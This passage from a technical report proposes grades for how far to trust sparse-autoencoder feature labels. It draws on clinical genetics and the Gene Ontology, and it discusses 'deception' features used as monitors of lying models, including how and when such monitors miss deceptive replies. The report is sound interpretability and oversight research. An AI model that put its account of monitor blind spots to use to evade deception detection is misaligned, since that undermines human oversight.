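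The standard lists 28 criteria and gives each a default weight. For instance, a well-established laboratory experiment showing that a variant damages the gene's function is strong evidence that the variant is pathogenic. The variant's absence from large population databases is moderate evidence, and a prediction of damage by several computer programs is only supporting evidence. A variant is classified as likely pathogenic if it meets one strong and one moderate criterion, and as pathogenic if it meets two strong ones. If the evidence conflicts or meets too few criteria, the variant is classified as uncertain.

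Two of the standard's rules would transfer to feature labels almost unchanged. The first is to count agreeing predictions from different computer programs as one piece of evidence, because the programs work in similar ways. Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores also tend to share their passages and scorer, so three good scores for a label should count once. The second is that a laboratory must name the disease and inheritance pattern whenever it calls a variant pathogenic, which serves the same purpose as stating a label's scope.

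Richards and colleagues warn that doctors are likely to treat a "pathogenic" result as a reason to change a patient's care. According to a 2018 guideline on inherited heart disease, cited in *From Genomics to Precision Cardiology*, a variant of uncertain significance should not by itself lead to predictive tests on relatives or to an irreversible decision, such as implanting a defibrillator or listing a patient for a transplant. Doctors can still discuss the variant with colleagues, test affected family members and reassess it when new evidence appears. Most uncertain variants eventually turn out to be benign or likely benign.

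Under a similar rule for features, an uncertain label could justify running an experiment or looking more closely at a transcript, but not closing a user's account. This would limit the harm from wrong labels while still letting people use uncertain ones.

### Evidence codes for genes

The Gene Ontology is a shared vocabulary for what genes do. Like the public label databases, it relies on software for most of its annotations. *A guide to best practices for Gene Ontology (GO) manual annotation*, from 2013, reports that people had made 1.1 million of the 126 million annotations, less than 1 per cent.

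Each Gene Ontology (GO) annotation has a code for the kind of evidence behind it. The GO Consortium's *Guide to GO evidence codes* includes "Inferred from Direct Assay", for an experiment that measured the function directly, and "Inferred from Mutant Phenotype", for an experiment that examined the effects of changing the gene. The code for electronic annotation means that software assigned the function and no person reviewed it. Users who want only experimental results can filter out annotations with other codes.

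The codes don't rank annotations. The Gene Ontology Consortium warned in a 2018 version of the guide that a code "cannot be used as a measure of the quality of the annotation", because a method's results depend on how well people apply it. A gene can have the same function listed several times with different codes if several kinds of evidence support it.

Feature databases could adopt such codes with almost no effort. A label might carry one code for "model's guess from top-activating examples", another for "misses counted on new texts" and a third for "ablation", the closest equivalent to a mutant phenotype. Software could add the first code to tens of millions of existing labels. Readers could then see immediately that most labels have never been tested, though the codes would not tell them whether a tested label had passed.

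### Grades without a track record

The most important thing that doesn't carry over is the ability to check grades against later results. The 90 per cent threshold for "likely pathogenic" may be arbitrary, but it can be tested. *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?* tests it by looking at how laboratories later reclassified such variants in ClinVar, a public database of laboratories' conclusions. The check is imperfect because a later classification is also an expert judgement, but it could reveal a class that was wrong half the time.

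Nobody has graded a few thousand feature labels, retested them years later with better methods and counted how many failed. Until somebody does, saying that labels of a certain grade are 90 per cent likely to be right would be a guess. The study could be small. If 29 labels chosen at random from one grade all passed a thorough retest, this would support the claim that more than 90 per cent of labels at that grade are right, because if only 90 per cent were right, the chance of all 29 passing would be about $0.9^{29}$, which is less than 5 per cent.

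Evidence about a variant can also build up for decades, since the same variant occurs in many patients, and laboratories worldwide can add to its record. A feature, however, belongs to one SAE, and its record may be worthless once developers retrain the model.

Features have the advantage of being quick to test. An engineer can run a feature on 30,000 more texts, which is far easier than finding 30,000 more patients with a rare genetic variant. For claims about when a feature fires, measured error rates can therefore largely replace a track record. They can't replace it when nobody can identify the true cases, as with lies about information that only the model has, or when the claim is that the model computes with the concept.

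### The Mechanistic Validity framework

The website Mechanistic Validity, cited earlier for its case study of SAE features, contains the most detailed attempt to grade interpretability claims. Its pages are unsigned, and its overview is dated May 2026. It borrows openly from GRADE and from older work on causal inference in epidemiology and social science.

The framework examines a claim under five headings, which it calls types of validity:

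- construct: whether the concept is clear and the claim could turn out false;
- internal: whether experiments show a causal role;
- external: whether the result holds under other conditions;
- measurement: whether the instrument is reliable;
- interpretive: whether the description goes further than the evidence.

About 27 criteria fall under these headings. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* sorts claims into five tiers, each of which includes all the requirements of the tiers below it.

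| Tier | Main evidence required | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined concept, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | An SAE feature that fires mostly on nouns |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablation changes the behaviour more than ablating a random control of the same size | Most published circuits |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The component reproduces the behaviour with little help, affects other behaviour much less and gives repeatable results | A circuit for comparing years |
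| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or other model sizes | Induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in a text |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every part has a known function, a new numerical prediction proved right, and the limits of the claim have been tested | A tiny model that does modular addition |

A circuit is a group of a model's components that carry out a task together.

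There are also two side verdicts. "Disconfirmed" means that the evidence contradicts the claim. "Underdetermined" means that two or more explanations fit the evidence about equally well. For example, one published circuit may track variable names in a computer program or may only copy words from a fixed position, and nobody has run the experiment that would decide between them.

Underdetermined would be a useful verdict for many feature labels. By Bayes' rule,

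$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \cdot \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are rival labels, such as "deception" and "formal denial", and $E$ is the evidence. If the top-activating examples are all false denials by companies, they are about equally likely under both labels. The first ratio on the right is then about 1, and the examples have given no reason to prefer either label. An explainer will still write down only one of them.

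The framework places SAE features as a class between Proposed and Causally suggestive. The strongest ones, which reappear with other seeds and respond to steering, come close to Causally suggestive, and the rest stay at Proposed. Mechanistic Validity gives three main reasons for this placement: no different method has found the same features, other training runs often don't find them, and researchers seldom rule out rival labels. The first two suggest that features "may be properties of the dictionary rather than properties of the model".

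### A scheme built for circuits

The framework's low verdict is reasonable for the claim it grades, that features are units the model itself computes with. The low overlap between seeds and the good scores of partly random SAEs both support this verdict. But the framework was designed for claims that a component carries out a particular computation, and its tiers don't work well for other claims about features.

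In Mechanistic Validity, a claim needs an ablation experiment to leave the first tier, however much evidence there is about misses and false alarms. The paper's examples for this tier include a probe with 90 per cent accuracy. By the same rule, the probes that Google uses to detect misuse of Gemini would be there too if nobody had tested them by intervention. A label guessed from forty passages would share the tier with a detector checked on 30,000 texts, even though that difference matters most to an engineer choosing a monitor.

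The third tier has a different problem. It requires sufficiency, which for a circuit means that the behaviour largely survives when researchers ablate everything else:

$$\frac{F(C)}{F(M)} \ge \tau$$

Here $F(M)$ is the whole model's performance on the task, $F(C)$ is its performance with only the circuit $C$ intact, and $\tau$ is a threshold set by the researcher. Even for circuits, the result depends on the method. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* reports that a well-known circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's performance when researchers replaced other components' activations with averages, but less than 50 per cent with other methods. For a single SAE feature, the test hardly makes sense, because a model with only one of its tens of thousands of features intact could not write a sentence. The case study of SAE features instead accepts steering as "a form of sufficiency", but steering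 is a much easier test because it leaves the rest of the model running.

Experiments have also begun to fill some of the gaps in the case study. The case study lists specificity as untested, for example, but the experiments on Gemma 2's translation feature included a weak test of it on other tasks. In the Pythia study with matched controls, nearly half of the features strongly linked to a particular token passed an ablation test that almost no control passed. Those features seem to qualify for the second tier, though they were not typical.

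The framework's pages also contradict one another. Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* puts Triangulated below Mechanistically supported, the reverse of the order in *Verdicts*. It also states that no published paper has reached Validated, but *Case Studies* lists two claims as Validated. The circuit for comparing years is an example of the third tier on one page and the second on another. These errors are easy to fix, but the last is worrying because it suggests that people who know the criteria well can place the same evidence in different tiers. The framework would be more convincing if two independent raters had applied it to the same claims and reported how often they agreed.

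### A single cut-off and a sorting rule

Most researchers who need to separate good labels from bad ones use a simpler method, such as a cut-off on one score. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary for four small language models from different developers, so that a label written for one model could be reused for the others. They evaluated labels with the four FADE measures and, for their main comparison, kept only those with a clarity of at least 0.9.

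Clarity compares texts written to fit the label with random text. A cut-off of 0.9 is demanding because it corresponds to an AUROC of 0.95. With ordinary SAEs trained separately for each model, 4.1 to 10.2 per cent of labels passed. With the shared dictionary, 10.6 per cent passed when each feature had one label for all four models. The share rose to 21.7 per cent when each feature had a separate label for each model, but Ognev and colleagues point out that this gave every feature four chances to pass.

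The labels that passed did much worse on the other measures. The table shows the range of averages across these six sets of labels.

| Measure | Average among labels with clarity of at least 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.95–0.98 |
| Responsiveness | 0.56–0.64 |
| Purity | 0.37–0.46 |
| Faithfulness | 0.22–0.41 |

With purity this low, a monitor built on a typical label from this group could raise many false alarms, despite the label's near-perfect clarity score. Ognev and colleagues sensibly used the cut-off because the other three measures mean little if the label doesn't describe the feature. They did not propose it as a test of reliability, so passing such a cut-off shouldn't count as a high grade.

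A recent proposal on an online forum sorts features before anyone labels them. It uses a language model to turn the words around each feature's strongest activations into vectors, then computes how similar the vectors are. If the words just before the peaks, or those just after, are much alike, a method that needs little compute, such as counting words, can write the label. If a pattern appears only in the whole passage, a leading language model writes the label. If there is no clear pattern, the feature goes to a person.

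The proposal is untested. If it works, it will save money, but its tiers grade labels by cost, not reliability. A word counter run only on a feature's strongest activations could label it "Dallas" and miss everything else the feature responds to. A person who spent a day on an "obscure" feature might produce a much more reliable label. A database could include both kinds of grade, as long as nobody assumed that a feature that was easy to label had been labelled correctly.

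### Three ways to combine mixed results

When a label does well on some tests and badly on others, a scheme can add up the results, go by the worst one or report them separately. GRADE mostly adds them up, since each problem lowers the same rating. Richards and colleagues considered a points system for genetic variants, which most of the people they consulted wanted, but decided against it because fixed points would imply more precise knowledge than anyone had.

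Their rules still come close to a points system. If a supporting criterion is worth 1 point, a moderate one 2 and a strong one 4, five of the six routes to "likely pathogenic" need a minimum of exactly 6 points. For example, one strong and one moderate criterion make 4 + 2, three moderate ones make 2 + 2 + 2, and one moderate and four supporting ones make 2 + 4. The main difference is that in a points system, evidence that a variant is benign would cancel evidence that it is pathogenic, whereas the standard classifies a variant with contradictory evidence as uncertain.

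Mechanistic Validity goes by the worst result. The highest tier a claim can reach is

$$\text{tier}_{\max} = \min(c_1, c_2, c_3, c_4, c_5)$$

where each $c$ is the highest tier that the evidence under one of the five headings allows. Good evidence under one heading therefore can't make up for bad evidence under another.

The third option is a profile, which keeps a separate entry for each kind of evidence. The Gene Ontology's codes work somewhat like this, though they record only the type of test. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) uses a language model to check explanations of circuits against a list of guidelines and report the status of each guideline. In its example, a toy explanation met most of the guidelines but failed the one on repeating the search from several random starting points.

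A hypothetical example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a feature is labeled "deception in chat replies", and researchers have tested that label in English on one model. Each result scores from 0 for a clear failure to 3 for a strong success.

| Test | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic score | 0.81 on average over five draws, against 0.58 for the best label-free rule | 3 |
| Search for counterexamples | None in ten rounds | 3 |
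| Misses | Fires on all 59 new deceptive replies | 3 |
| False alarms | Silent on 30,000 honest replies | 3 |
| Retrained SAEs | No match in any of four | 0 |
| Ablation | The model lies as often as before | 0 |

The label's total is 12 out of 18, which looks fairly good, but its worst result is 0, which puts it at the bottom of the scale. Grading by either number would mislead some users. An engineer who wants a monitor for English chat needs the results on misses and false alarms, which are excellent, and doesn't need results from retrained SAEs while using this one. Grading by the worst result would rule the feature out for that engineer. A researcher who wants to report that the model uses this feature to lie should take the ablation result as a reason not to, and a total of 12 might hide that result.

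The total can also mislead the engineer. It would still be 12 if all four retrained SAEs had contained the feature but the feature had fired on only 10 of the 59 deceptive replies. The monitor would then miss about five out of six deceptive replies.

A profile avoids these mistakes because each user can look at the relevant entries, but someone browsing thousands of labels won't read a profile for each one. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* rejects any single summary score because two claims with the same score can have very different strengths. The framework then assigns a tier, which has the same problem because it is also a single summary.

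A better compromise is to keep the profile and apply the weakest-link rule separately for each use:

$$g(u) = \min_{i \in R(u)} e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the result of test $i$, and $R(u)$ is the set of tests required for use $u$. If the monitor requires only the tests for misses and false alarms, the invented feature gets a 3. A claim about how the model lies also requires the ablation test, so the feature gets a 0 for that claim. Someone has to choose the required tests before seeing the results, because otherwise it is too easy to dismiss a failed test as irrelevant.

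The formula also needs a rule for tests that nobody has done. A 0 for "no match in four retrained SAEs" is evidence against a claim about the model, but a 0 for "never tested in Serbian" would only mean that evidence is missing. Either 0 should stop someone from relying on the label for the purpose the test covers. If the label failed the test, they may need a different feature, but if nobody has run the test, they should run it.

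## Four grades for feature labels and what each permits

Evidence about a feature label can show how well the label predicts when the feature fires, or what happens to the model's output when someone changes the feature. The four grades below cover the first kind of evidence, and a separate causal mark covers the second. Both the grades and the mark are new to this report and based on published evidence, and no laboratory or label database uses them. The most similar scheme is a list of validation levels in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, which also states what each level "still cannot tell you". That list ranks firing tests and intervention tests in a single order, although a feature can pass either kind and fail the other.

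| Grade | Evidence required | Inference supported | Inference not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | A person or model wrote the label after reading the feature's top-activating examples | The feature's strongest activations may have this concept in common | The feature fires on most cases of the concept, or on little else |
| Predictive | On held-out natural text, over several draws, the label scores higher than shuffled labels and the best label-free rule | The label carries information about when the feature fires | The concept is present because the feature fired |
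| Tested | The label survives a documented search for counterexamples, and testers have measured recall and false alarms in a stated scope | Within that scope, the feature fires on about this share of true cases and this share of other texts | The same rates hold for other languages, text types or models |
| Monitor-ready | Testers fixed the threshold in advance, measured error rates on text like that in use, and compared the feature with a probe | An alert has about this chance of being a true case | The model meant to deceive, or every text without an alert is clean |

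Each grade includes the requirements of the grades above it in the table. A label's grade applies only within its scope, so calling a label "tested" is meaningless without stating the scope.

### What each grade permits

Nearly all public labels are tentative, and a tentative label is good enough for searching and forming hypotheses. A researcher can search for "sarcasm", open the transcripts where the feature with that label fired, and design an experiment around one of them. Findings from a transcript can be sound even if the label is wrong, because they come from reading the transcript itself.

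A predictive label helps researchers choose which features to study. It also supports cautious summaries over many features, such as "labels about grammar are more common in early layers", because mistakes in individual labels partly cancel out unless they are all in the same direction. The grade requires several samples of passages because van der Ben and colleagues found that a feature's score can change greatly from one sample to another.

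Labels can also pass by chance when someone tests a whole dictionary. If all 16,384 labels in a dictionary were meaningless, about 820 would still pass a test at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that common methods of validating features do not control the false discovery rate, the share of mistakes among the features a study reports as real. A researcher who picks the highest-scoring labels should therefore retest them on new passages before calling any of them predictive.

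A tested label supports claims about a single feature, such as "fires on 80 per cent of deceptive replies and 1 per cent of honest ones in English chat". It also permits sorting text offline, where nobody acts on one result alone. Known error rates even allow a correction to the total. If the feature fires on a share $p$ of a collection, with recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, the share of texts that contain the concept is

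$$b = \frac{p - f}{r - f}$$

Suppose the feature above fires on 3,000 of 100,000 transcripts. Then $b$ is 0.02/0.79, or about 2.5 per cent, so roughly 2,500 transcripts are deceptive. Only about 2,000 of them are among the 3,000 that the feature flagged. The feature is therefore much better for estimating the total than for sorting individual transcripts.

A monitor-ready label permits alerts that start a review. Testers have to set the threshold before the test, because one chosen afterwards can fit chance variation in the test data. For example, a threshold just above the highest activation in 30,000 honest replies is guaranteed to give no false alarms on those replies, but it would give about one on average in the next 30,000.

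The comparison with a probe guards against choosing a feature only because its label sounds right. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, lie detectors that used SAE features from one layer of Gemma 2 27B mostly did as well as detectors that used the raw activations, or slightly worse. A feature can still be useful if it doesn't outperform the probe, since compute also matters. In *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, Mallagundla and Patel (2026) trained small classifiers on 150 SAE features from each of ten layers to identify the topic of each token as a Gemma 3 model wrote a reply. Classifiers that used the raw activations did as well only when they were several times larger. That could be a good reason to use features for topics, though these classifiers were trained on labelled examples and didn't depend on the features having accurate labels.

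An alert means that the text resembles the test's true cases closely enough for someone to read it, but it doesn't justify a conclusion about the model's intent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* similarly recommends using a feature to route text to closer review, and never letting an automated action depend directly on whether the feature activates. Blocking a reply because a "deception" feature fired would break that rule even if the feature had very low error rates.

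The wording of a claim can show its grade. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) pairs levels of evidence with "licensed wording" for scientific claims. For a feature, a tentative label might read "may respond to deception", a predictive label might read "tends to fire on deception", and a tested label might give the measured rates and their scope. A monitor's alert would read "flagged for review" instead of "deception detected".

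### The place of human agreement

Agreement between people can't raise a grade, because people can agree on a wrong label. But it helps check the label's wording. If two readers can't agree on which new texts contain "deception", nobody can count the feature's misses, and the label needs a clearer definition before anyone tests it.

Agreement between people and a model is a check on the scorer, which is how Liu and colleagues use it. But a scorer that agrees well with people can still make a test of a rare concept unreliable. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is deceptive, and the scorer recognises every deceptive reply but also wrongly marks 1 per cent of honest ones as deceptive. It will then mark about ten honest replies as deceptive for every reply that really is. Measured against the scorer's labels, a perfect feature would seem to have a recall of about 9 per cent. People need to read the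 replies that the scorer marks as deceptive before those replies count as true cases.

### Why the causal mark stands apart

| Mark | Evidence required | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Untested | None, or an intervention without controls | None about effects |
| Effect shown | Changing the feature, at several strengths, moves the output as the label suggests, and does so more than changing matched features | Changing the feature has this effect on prompts like those in the test |
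| Specific effect shown | Other behaviours also stay the same, on tests that could have revealed a change | The effect is mostly limited to the named behaviour on such prompts |

If a well-controlled intervention finds no effect, that result belongs beside the mark too, since "untested" alone would hide it.

A feature can have almost no effect on a model's output even when there is good evidence about when it fires. Guo and colleagues studied Gemma 2 9B completing the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and ranked features with a method that uses only recorded activations and outputs. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 34.9 to 40.3 per cent, even though the second ablation changed the model's activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example after their main analysis, so it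 doesn't show how common the problem is.

A feature can also steer a concept that it fails to detect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* describes a small artificial network that stored some pairs of concepts at opposite ends of one direction. The SAE learned a single feature for each such direction, and an SAE feature can fire only at the positive end. In all five pairs, the feature never fired when the concept at the negative end was present. Pushing the activation towards the negative end still brought out that concept, and changed its output 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the average of the others. An engineer could steer precisely with such a feature, but a monitor built on it would miss every case of that concept. The same audit of a real SAE for GPT-2 matched only seven of 83 concepts to a feature, and in one of those seven matches the feature never fired on its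 concept. Seven matches are too few to estimate how often this happens in real models.

For these reasons the mark can't replace measured error rates. It permits steering and explanatory claims for labels graded predictive or higher. Steering requires that minimum because doubling or ablating a feature changes the model only where the feature fires, so an operator who hasn't tested a description of when it fires can't predict which replies will change. An explanation such as "the model refused because its 'danger' feature was active" also requires a label that fairly describes the feature's activity.

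A researcher can report the raw result of an intervention on a feature with a tentative label, because a statement like "Doubling feature 5717 at layer 10 raised translation scores by 4.6 points" doesn't use the label. Claiming that a model has a separate unit for a concept takes a high grade and a good mark, and the feature should also reappear in retrained dictionaries, which neither the grades nor the mark require.

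### What a silent feature permits one to conclude

If a feature has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $f$, and a share $b$ of texts contain the concept, the probability that a text contains it although the feature is silent is

$$P(\text{concept} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{b(1-r)}{b(1-r) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

When a feature's label is tentative, $r$ is unknown, so the feature being inactive permits no conclusion about the concept. Most of the deception-labelled features that DeLeeuw and colleagues examined were inactive while the models lied in the party game. In a second experiment, they gave Llama models prompts that offered a chance of insider trading and compared all the features, regardless of label. The features that best separated replies that made the trade from refusals had labels such as "Quantity fields in structured data" and "Trade execution code patterns". These features may respond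 only to the text of a trade, but an auditor who checked only the features labelled "deception" would not have looked at them.

A predictive label is hardly better in this respect, because its score doesn't measure how often the feature stays inactive on text that fits the label. If the feature is inactive, the text lacks whatever triggers it, which may be much narrower than the label.

For a tested label, the formula gives an answer within the label's scope. Suppose 10 per cent of the replies in a collection are deceptive and the false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. When the feature does not fire, the probability that a reply is deceptive falls from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent if recall is 95 per cent, but only to about 6 per cent if recall is 40 per cent.

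A monitor-ready label also supports conclusions about a whole stream of text. If recall is 95 per cent and misses are independent, the chance of missing both of two deceptive replies is $0.05^2$, or 0.25 per cent. A month without alerts would then be good evidence that the stream contained few or no deceptive replies of the kinds in the test, but no evidence about other kinds. Misses stop being independent when a model repeats one unfamiliar way of lying, which could produce a hundred misses in a row. No grade permits the conclusion that a model is honest because a feature did not activate.

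### Three published cases

A feature labeled "reasoning" that Ma and colleagues selected in Gemma 3 4B did not fire on arithmetic about stickers but did fire on a story about coffee beans. After these failures, the label can't become "tested", and the sensible response is to withdraw it. A new label, such as "first-person narration with words like 'first' and 'thoroughly'", would start at "tentative". It would still need a search for counterexamples in new texts, and then recall and false-alarm rates from a random sample.

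The causal mark for this feature is "untested". Ma and colleagues steered with three top "reasoning" features, but in the larger Gemma 3 12B. On problems from a mathematics competition, the model's accuracy was 26.7 per cent without steering and 26.7, 20.0 and 10.0 per cent with the three features. On difficult science questions, it fell from 37.9 per cent to between 13.6 and 33.3 per cent. These results don't support the label, but they are at most weak evidence against it. The published figures include no unrelated features for comparison, and steering just as strongly with any feature might have lowered accuracy by a similar amount.

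The "Olympic athletes" feature, number 4327 at layer 40 of Gemma 3 27B, has a tentative label and a causal mark of "untested". Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave it similar labels, "Olympic athletes" and "Olympic athletes and comebacks". Karne reports one sentence, in Serbian Cyrillic, on which the feature did not activate.

It isn't even clear that the feature should have activated here. The sentence is about a visually impaired skier, who would normally compete in Paralympic events, and nobody has specified whether the label covers those. A predictive grade would need a score with the usual controls. A tested grade would need many sentences about Olympic athletes in each language and script, and others about footballers, local races and the history of the Games.

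The causal evidence is much better for Gemma 2's translation feature, feature 5717 at layer 10, which gets the mark "effect shown". Nguyen and colleagues tested it at several strengths and against 21 other candidates. They also amplified, as a control, 20 features that had passed their search in the original English-to-Chinese setting but not in all four settings. The best of these raised the translation score by only 0.65 points. Feature 5717 can't yet be marked "specific effect shown" because many of the model's scores on the other tasks were too low to reveal much harm.

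The label "starts a translation" is only tentative as a claim about when the feature fires. The search required a feature to fire in more than 60 per cent of cases at a chosen position in the prompt, so the feature could still miss nearly 40 per cent of cases there. Every prompt in the search was a translation request, so the search did not measure the feature's false-alarm rate.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), who introduced the search in *Finding the Translation Switch*, confirmed that misses occur. They selected translation examples that did not activate such features and used them as training data. They also highlighted two other features, at layers 12 and 13. Amplifying the one at layer 12 cut unfaithful output from 19 to 10 per cent in English-to-Chinese translation, so feature 5717 may not be the only one with this role. Their findings carried over to a larger Gemma 2 model but not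 to Llama.

An operator who already knows that a prompt asks for a translation could reasonably try doubling feature 5717. Before using the feature to detect such prompts, the operator would need to count how often it fires on other prompts, such as questions about grammar or requests to summarise a foreign article.

### When a grade lapses

| Event | Effect on the grade | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train the model further | The grade and the causal mark lapse | Repeat the tests on the new version |
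| Researchers train a new dictionary | Labels in the new dictionary start at tentative | Find the closest match to the old feature and test it |
| Someone rewords the label | The new wording starts at tentative | Judge the test texts again, leaving out those that prompted the change |
| An engineer changes the threshold or the way of combining tokens | "Tested" and "monitor-ready" lapse | Count misses and false alarms again |
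| The feature meets a new language, text type or length | The grade holds only in the old scope | Test on the new material |
| The concept becomes rarer or more common | Error rates may hold, but precision changes | Recalculate precision and decide whether the monitor is still useful |
| Developers penalise the model when the feature fires | The grade and the causal mark lapse | Collect new true cases and test again |

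A label may still be correct after its grade lapses. Nguyen and colleagues used a dictionary made for the base version of Gemma 2 in experiments on the version trained to follow instructions, and feature 5717 still had its effect. This is encouraging, but they knew it only because they tested the second version.

When only the dictionary changes, an engineer can keep using the old one, and the old grade stays valid. An engineer who switches can't assume the new dictionary contains the same features just because it does well on benchmarks, since Ghosh and colleagues found that dictionaries with different features can perform similarly. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends recording the exact versions of the model and the SAE. In that study, retraining a poor SAE with the Windows build of the same software instead of the Linux build changed how many features passed.

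Rewording a label is the easiest change to overlook. Karne notes that Neuronpedia can change its labels and gives no version number or date with them. Karne therefore published a saved copy of the labels in the study. If a website stored a grade beside a label that was later reworded, the grade could appear next to wording that nobody had tested. A grade should therefore include the label's exact wording and the date of the test.

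### Objections to grading

One objection is that grades give false assurance. People will quote "tested" or "monitor-ready" and leave out the scope. Testers may also reach a grade by trying several reasonable methods and reporting the one that worked. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how much such choices matter for claims about circuits. It compared about 7,600 defensible combinations of analysis choices for the same model and task. If a share $p_k$ of the analyses lead to claim $k$, the chance that two randomly chosen analyses disagree is

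$$F = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

The result was 0.73, above the limit of 0.20 that the study had set in advance. The most common claim, made in 41 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour depended on many components in early layers. The second most common, made in 28 per cent, was that it depended on few components in late layers. Feature labels may be less sensitive than circuits, because counting misses involves fewer choices than tracing a mechanism, but nobody has run the same experiment on labels.

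Testers can reduce this problem by publishing the texts, the definition of the concept, the threshold and the pass mark before they run the feature, and by reporting failed attempts. Carelessness about scope is harder to prevent. But ungraded labels probably give more false assurance, because nothing marks the untested ones. Researchers could test whether grades help by giving auditors the same transcripts and labels, some deliberately wrong, showing grades to half the auditors, and counting each group's mistakes. They could also have two people grade the same evidence independently. Until someone does both, the grades are a way to organise evidence, with no record of preventing errors.

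The other objection, that full testing costs too much for millions of features, is true of the higher grades. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection, scoring a million labels on five draws, each with a shuffled-label control, would cost roughly $60,000 to $70,000, which a large laboratory could afford. Searching for counterexamples would cost far more. Ma and colleagues needed about two hours on one high-end processor to examine up to 20 features, or at least six minutes each. At that rate, a million features would take about 100,000 hours, or more than 11 years, on the same processor. Paying for the model that writes the texts, or for people to check them, would add to the cost.

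But very few labels need a high grade. A monitor might use ten features, and a paper might make claims about three. The rest can stay tentative until someone wants to rely on them. Audits can therefore miss an important feature, because nobody may ever test it if its label looks uninteresting. Preventing this would require testing many more labels, but a random sample can at least show how far to trust a dictionary's labels in general. Running the same search on 300 randomly chosen labels would take about 30 hours of processor time and would estimate the share that survive to within about six percentage points.
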